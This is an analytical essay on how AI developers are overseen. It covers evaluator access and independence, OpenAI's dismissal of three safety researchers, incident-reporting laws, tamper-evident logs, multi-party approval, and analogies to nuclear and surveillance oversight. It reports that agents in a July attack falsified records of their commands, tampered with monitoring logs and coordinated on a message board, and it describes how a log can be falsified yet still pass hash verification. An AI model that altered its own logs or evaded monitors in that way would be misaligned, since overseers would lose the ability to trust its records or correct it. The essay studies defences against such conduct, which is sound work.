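The companies' more serious argument is that an evaluator with broad access could take a training method to a competitor, on purpose or by accident. This is a real concern because METR has examined models from four competing developers. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

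The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Apollo needs to know which behaviour OpenAI rewarded to judge whether training encouraged a model to deceive its developers. OpenAI's competitors would also like to know this. If OpenAI redacts the details, readers have to trust Apollo's conclusion without being able to follow its reasoning.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, at least with some evaluators.

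Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, that it only redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Letting evaluators disclose major redactions is better than the rule for the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

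A right to approve whole reports lets a company block findings that contain no secrets, while a right to remove secrets only lets it delete details such as the name of a dataset. Anthropic's rule is also hard to justify by evaluators' inexperience, because a new evaluator who misunderstands a model could publish the company's correction next to the original claim.

### Payment and future access

Companies can also influence evaluators without changing their reports. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, proposes that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. More than 100 people had signed the letter when the Forum published it on 18 September, and more than 200 by October.

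Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and it had already partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients. A critical report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's payments depend on the findings, but their other business relationship seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's conditions. Anthropic says that it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

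Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI also looks like contract work, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but helping a company debug its training is a different job from auditing the company. The public should probably treat Goodfire as a useful supplier and look to the other three for independent findings.

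METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence. They point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends this criticism to much of the field. Several of the Forum's twelve member organisations share staff or board members, and many grew with funding from the effective altruism movement. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

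These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. A small field will have overlapping staff, and people who have worked at an AI company are often the ones who know where to look. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a stronger argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1 doesn't check for pending job offers, recent employment or past consulting. It also can't deal with an evaluator's worry that the company won't invite it back.

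There is some direct evidence for that last problem. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions in writing and redacting the report.

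This was honest, and wanting future investigations to happen is a reasonable motive. But a company can benefit from that motive without asking for anything. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would not solve this problem while the companies still decide who gets access.

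### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak and Balesni are the first two names on the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

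OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three dismissed safety researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had shared. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

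The researchers gave a different account. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

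Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three researchers shared. Both could be partly true, because someone who works with people outside the company every day might break a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought the job required. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not say the dismissals were connected to the Hugging Face investigation.

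Whoever is right, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so their safest choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones. His account is secondhand, and he is in dispute with OpenAI.

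In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models monitorable and maintain open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. The November agreements fulfilled part of the first request, but Korbak publicly called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. The lists of approved staff make the rules clearer, but mostly by reducing the number of people who may talk.

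### What the law compels

A company can refuse any of these agreements or let it expire. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, doesn't change that. The one-page document calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should work or what they should see. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it gives neither officials nor auditors a right to any monitoring record.

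The Accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. But this shows how easy the Accord is to satisfy, since OpenAI could cite it whether the agreements gave narrow access or the employee-like access that Altman had promised.

#### California and New York

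California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. However, the law doesn't give the office or an outside auditor a general right to read the monitoring records behind these reports and summaries.

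The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that falsified records of their commands might qualify. OpenAI could dispute this, and an official without the records would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

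SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable authority inside the company. The law doesn't list outside nonprofits such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern straight to an evaluator has less protection under this law than one who takes it to the state.

Two other Californian bills dealt with those who do the checking. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits. These bodies could demand records from developers who wanted certification, but other developers would not have to show them anything. AB 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the state assembly the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report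 misconduct by them. These measures could help with conflicts of interest, but they would not give auditors access to a company's logs.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. With a shorter deadline, officials learn of incidents sooner, but they still depend mainly on the developer's description. The deadline also can't make a company report an incident that its monitors missed.

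California's lawsuit against OpenAI can give the state much more access. Each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other, and these might include the staff messages from 27 June that no embedded evaluator can read. But this access comes only after the harm, and OpenAI can contest the demands or settle before it has to hand over much.

#### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest powers to inspect, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including models that American companies offer in Europe. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. This could include monitoring records, if the Commission can explain why it needs them.

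If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a Union-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike any of the evaluators at OpenAI, these experts could therefore have access that the company can't lawfully refuse. The public might still learn little, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

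The main doubt is whether these powers apply to a model before its release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. If that exemption applies, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what its unreleased model did in the July attack, even though the victim was another company.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. Although these agents reached the real world, OpenAI had planned for them to stay in a sandbox. But some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the incident may still fall under the rules if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe.

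A better argument is that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the risks of developing them, as well as of selling and using them. That requirement loses much of its meaning if the Commission reads Article 2(8) as exempting everything before release. However, Article 55 applies to companies as providers of models they place on the market. It is much less certain to cover an experimental model that never leaves the company, which is the kind outsiders have the most trouble examining by other means.

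## Ways to divide and limit monitoring power

A right to inspect a developer's records is of little use if the staff who keep them can change them before an inspection. The European Commission's experts would face this problem, and so would the ministry that pays benefits through agents run by ten engineers at an AI company. The ministry could demand many safeguards, but most limit only one or two of the engineers' four abilities: seeing what others can't, deciding what counts as a violation, suppressing or releasing alerts, and stopping or redirecting the agents.

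### Logs that reveal changes

A *tamper-evident log* makes it harder to suppress an alert. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text and that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

own hash = H(previous hash, entry number, content)

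Suppose the log records how an engineer closed the alert about the 3,000 people whom the agents wrongly refused (these hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert: agents may be misreading a medical form | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | Engineer 4 closed the alert as noise | 7f3a | c21e |
| 3 | Engineer 4 raised the alert threshold | c21e | 90b5 |

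If Engineer 4 later changes entry 2 to "sent the alert to the ministry", its hash changes to, say, 5d08. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c21e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. He can repair the chain by recalculating entries 2 and 3, but then the last hash is no longer 90b5. The ministry can prove the forgery if it received 90b5 the same evening, but nobody can prove it if only the company has the hashes. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log run entirely by the operator doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

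*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to earlier work on digital timestamps by Haber and Stornetta, and cites Certificate Transparency as a version that already works across the internet. Its public logs list the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, so a bank can notice if somebody has obtained a false certificate in its name. Agent software is far behind. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

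Hash chains also can't reveal that an entry was never written. Dai and colleagues made one program falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed verification every time. Records can be incomplete without bad intent, too. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, because it rejects certain replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

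The remedy is for someone else to keep a second record. Dai and colleagues' test environment kept its own list of the messages between the agent software and the model. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 clean records. The ministry's post room already provides a similar record. If the company's log lists 500 refusals in a week when the post room sent 3,500 refusal letters, 3,000 refusals are missing from the log.

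*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows what such comparisons can prove. In one invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log contains a click on "confirm" for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's records are complete, this email disproves the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder because the auditor needs independent records of every email. If some are missing, the correct verdict is "undecidable". Engineer 4's company could therefore show the ministry a thousand properly handled alerts without proving that nobody ever closed one improperly.

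The agents may also tamper with the records, as some did in the July attack. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most critical security systems.

### Approval by several parties

The ministry could also require at least *k* of *n* independent parties to agree before anyone, including the engineers, can open a claimant's file or change the agents' instructions.

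Cryptography can enforce such a rule. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key to the files is a number, and each party gets a piece of it that is useless alone. For a rule of two out of three, suppose the key is 7. The system draws the line y = 7 + 3x, then gives the company the point (1, 10), the ministry (2, 13) and an ombudsman (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone doesn't help, since lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents even partial clues.)

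The choice of k and n matters a great deal. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 90% chance of answering a legitimate request within ten minutes, independently of the others:

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough parties agree to an abuse | Chance that enough answer in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 73% |
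| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99% |

Requiring all five parties to agree is safest against abuse but fails more than a quarter of the time when the request is urgent. Requiring three of the five is safer against abuse than a single approver and also fails less often on urgent requests. But these results hold only if the parties are independent. If the company pays all five, or they all approve whatever the same engineer's summary recommends, they are effectively one party.

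Organisations have used this method for years. Using the master key for the internet's address system, for instance, requires at least three of a site's seven appointed officers to take part. In AI monitoring, giving outsiders a share of the key is still mostly a proposal, though Anthropic's plan to store records in customers' own cloud accounts comes fairly close.

A locked archive also doesn't protect the data while the agents are using it. The agents have to read a medical letter to decide a claim, and an engineer with full control of the server might read it at the same time.

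### Summaries and secure hardware

Engineers who only need to know whether the system works could receive summaries instead of individual files. Anthropic already does this with Clio, and statistical offices have long withheld figures about very small groups. The ministry could limit the engineers to results that cover at least 30 claimants.

This helps against casual curiosity, but someone can still identify a person by combining permitted summaries. If one summary shows that 12 of 40 claimants in a street have a disability, and another shows that 11 of the 39 claimants under 80 do, the one claimant aged 80 or over has a disability. Adding small random errors to the figures makes such inferences less reliable. The threshold also hides small abuses. If an engineer delays the claims of 20 people in one village, no summary will show it, so an auditor still needs a way to open individual files.

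*Secure hardware* could protect the files while the agents use them. Some processors keep a program and its data in encrypted memory that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip calculates a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash with a built-in key. The ministry compares this hash with that of the version it approved, and the two would differ if an engineer had secretly changed the program. If they match, and that version refuses to open a file without two approvals, the ministry has evidence that the chip is enforcing the rule, without seeing any files.

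Such chips are on the market, and since 2024 Apple has used this approach for AI requests that an iPhone can't handle. But the hash proves only which program is running. If the approved program treats people who rent rooms informally as suspicious, the chip will still run that unfair rule. The protection can also fail. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The ministry's agents run on the company's servers, so the people the ministry needs protection from may have that access.

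A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that a calculation followed a certain rule which reveals nothing else about the data, would avoid this dependence on hardware. But in 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that proving one run of a fairly small language model took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for a working day's 8,000 claims would take 2,000 hours of computing. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models are still at the research stage.

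### Dividing the work inside institutions

The ministry has to separate the jobs to settle who writes the rules for alerts, because none of these tools does that. The engineers could run the monitor, the ministry's own staff could approve its rules and decide what to do about alerts, and a public audit office could check both. The engineers could then no longer decide alone what counts as a violation.

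A bill from US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan applies the same principle to the most powerful models. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, licensed private verifiers would look for dangers, an attorney general could seek to block a dangerous product, and a court would decide.

Dividing the work can also leave people without information they need. At OpenAI, for example, one team knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents did. If the ministry's auditors see only closed alerts and its caseworkers see only refused claims, neither group may notice that the alerts and refusals are connected. Someone needs the right to combine the records, and that person needs supervision too.

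Limits on purpose and retention reduce what can be abused. A purpose limit might allow the company to use claimants' letters only for deciding benefits, not for training models or preparing its next bid. This limit depends on people obeying it, and a later government can change it. Deletion is more dependable, because nobody can misuse a letter that no longer exists. It can conflict with the claimant's right to appeal, but the log can be kept after the letter is deleted. The aiAuthZ design erases the contents of old entries but keeps the hashes and the record of each decision, so auditors can still check the chain. Similarly, Zhao recommends that the second record contain only what an auditor needs for the check, so the post room would count letters without copying anybody's medical history.

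An engineer who sees a colleague close alerts improperly may be the only person able to work out what happened. Legal protection for employees who report can make suppressing alerts riskier, but a promise of anonymity does little when only ten people could have known. The law has to protect an engineer the company has already identified, including against dismissal for some other stated reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions a package of proposals before the US Congress that includes support for AI whistleblowers. California already has some protection of this kind.

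### Investigation after an incident

If the ministry discovers the 3,000 refusals a month later, it will want to know how they happened and whether anyone hid them. An independent investigator can limit an engineer's power to suppress alerts, because the engineer has to expect that someone will eventually examine his decisions.

METR proposed such investigations for AI on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also look for the cause in training and test whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. They would need to run the models themselves, read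 complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the investigation it then carried out with Redwood at OpenAI lasted six days.

The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The law lets the NTSB demand evidence and requires airlines to preserve wreckage and records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* relays an argument by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI that Congress should create a similar body for AI. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident needed OpenAI's consent to do so.

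The board also tries to find faults in the system rather than people to blame, which makes those involved more willing to talk. It spent a year investigating the collision over Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. CNN's *One year later, NTSB looks to determine cause of DC midair collision* (2026) reports that when the board presented its findings, a member stressed that its purpose was not to blame any person or organisation. AI companies currently have a reason to disclose less, since California's suit uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, therefore recommends trying out some legal protection for companies that report early and honestly, together with compulsory investigations of serious incidents and near misses.

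The NTSB's weakness is that it can only make recommendations. CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had rejected proposals to move helicopter routes away from the airport after a near-collision in 2013. According to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA after the crash and judged its response to 11 of them unacceptable, a disagreement the public could at least see.

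Investigators also need someone to keep the evidence. When the NTSB examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, it found that no federal rule required such systems to record crash data (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). GovAI wants the law to specify which data AI developers must preserve.

The US already had a review board for computer security, but it rested on a presidential order. The Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to give the board a basis in law. Congress didn't pass the bill, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. On 18 November 2026, two members of Congress proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According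 to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it could not enforce anything or assign liability, and would need a majority vote to open a case. It would be part of a government agency, so it might be less independent than the NTSB, especially if the incident involved the government's own use of AI.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades divided nuclear monitoring between states and outside inspectors. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it and take samples. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency photographs the unique scratches inside its traditional metal seals, so a state can't simply replace a broken seal with a copy.

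These methods work well for the places the inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, where they had regularly checked declared material but had no routine right to look in the other buildings. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which allows wider access and more environmental sampling but binds only the states that accept it.

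Detection was also not enough to stop North Korea. In 1992, samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. A state can also withdraw its cooperation, as Iran did in 2022 when it removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

The ministry could make Iraq's case harder to repeat by looking for agents that aren't on the company's list. If the engineers run an undeclared copy, it won't appear in any log of the declared agents, however well the ministry protects that log. Payment records and network traffic might reveal the copy. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap in July.

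### A court that hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a direct test of approval by an independent party. Since 1978, the government has needed permission from the court's judges for certain kinds of surveillance. The judges meet in secret and, for most of the court's history, heard only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, the court approved almost 34,000 requests and rejected about a dozen.

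The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the court is a rubber stamp, because the government may avoid making weak requests, and judges often demand changes before they approve one. Judge Reggie Walton told the Senate that about 24% of requests in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially after the court reviewed them.

The violations that came to light later are better evidence. In 2009, government lawyers admitted to the court that the National Security Agency had compared incoming phone records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the standard the court had set. In 2011, Judge John Bates found part of the agency's internet surveillance unconstitutional because it was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, which the court had not known when it approved the programme. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general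 found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

In each case, the judges had depended on the agencies for their facts. The ombudsman in the ministry example would have the same problem if Engineer 4 wrote every request to open a file. She could demand the underlying alert and later check whether a random sample of the opened files contained what he had claimed. The inspector general found the errors by going through the FBI's own records, which the judges had not seen. Since 2015, the court has also been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A lawyer for the claimants could do the same at the ministry.

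### Letting the watched look back

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, proposed a more radical remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin argued that the powerful will find ways to watch everyone else whatever the privacy laws say, so people should insist on being able to watch them in return.

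The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal visibility doesn't give people equal power. If a police officer demands your identity card, seeing his doesn't help much, because only he can make an arrest. Similarly, a claimant who discovers that Engineer 4 delayed her claim still can't pay her rent, and she has no comparable power over him.

Experience with police cameras partly supports both men. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the department first described the death as a medical incident. A bystander's video showed what had happened, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Without the video, the official account might have survived, but it took a court to punish the officer for what people had seen.

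Cameras controlled by the police have a weaker record. In Washington, D.C., David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned cameras in a trial of more than 2,000 officers. They found no meaningful effect on the use of force or complaints. The trial covered only one city, and officers without cameras may have behaved better because colleagues had them. Still, it suggests that recording people in power doesn't change much by itself. Who can obtain the recording, and what they can do with it, probably matters more.

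In the ministry's case, full reciprocity would serve claimants badly, since they would have to expose their medical letters to watch ten engineers. The ministry could instead publish what the engineers do, such as how many alerts they close and which rules they change. Each claimant could see who had opened her own file and take that evidence to a tribunal with the power to order payment. This arrangement is less symmetrical than the one Brin proposes, but it takes account of Schneier's objection.

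### The cost of every added approval

Each extra approval lengthens the time between an alert and a stop. The ministry's agents handle about 1,000 claims an hour. If three parties each take ten minutes and answer one after another, the agents process about 500 claims before anyone can stop them. Asking all three at once shortens the wait, but a single approver is still usually faster.

The ministry can avoid much of this delay by letting any one party pause the agents immediately. Two parties would have to agree before anyone restarted the agents, changed their instructions or opened the files. But the engineers could still threaten to pause the agents, so the ministry would need enough caseworkers to keep existing payments going.

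The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not have applied to the July attack.

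Those steps could keep a dangerous model switched off for months, but they are much too slow to halt an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The bill's other requirement, that companies keep the ability to shut down their own systems, is more useful for that.
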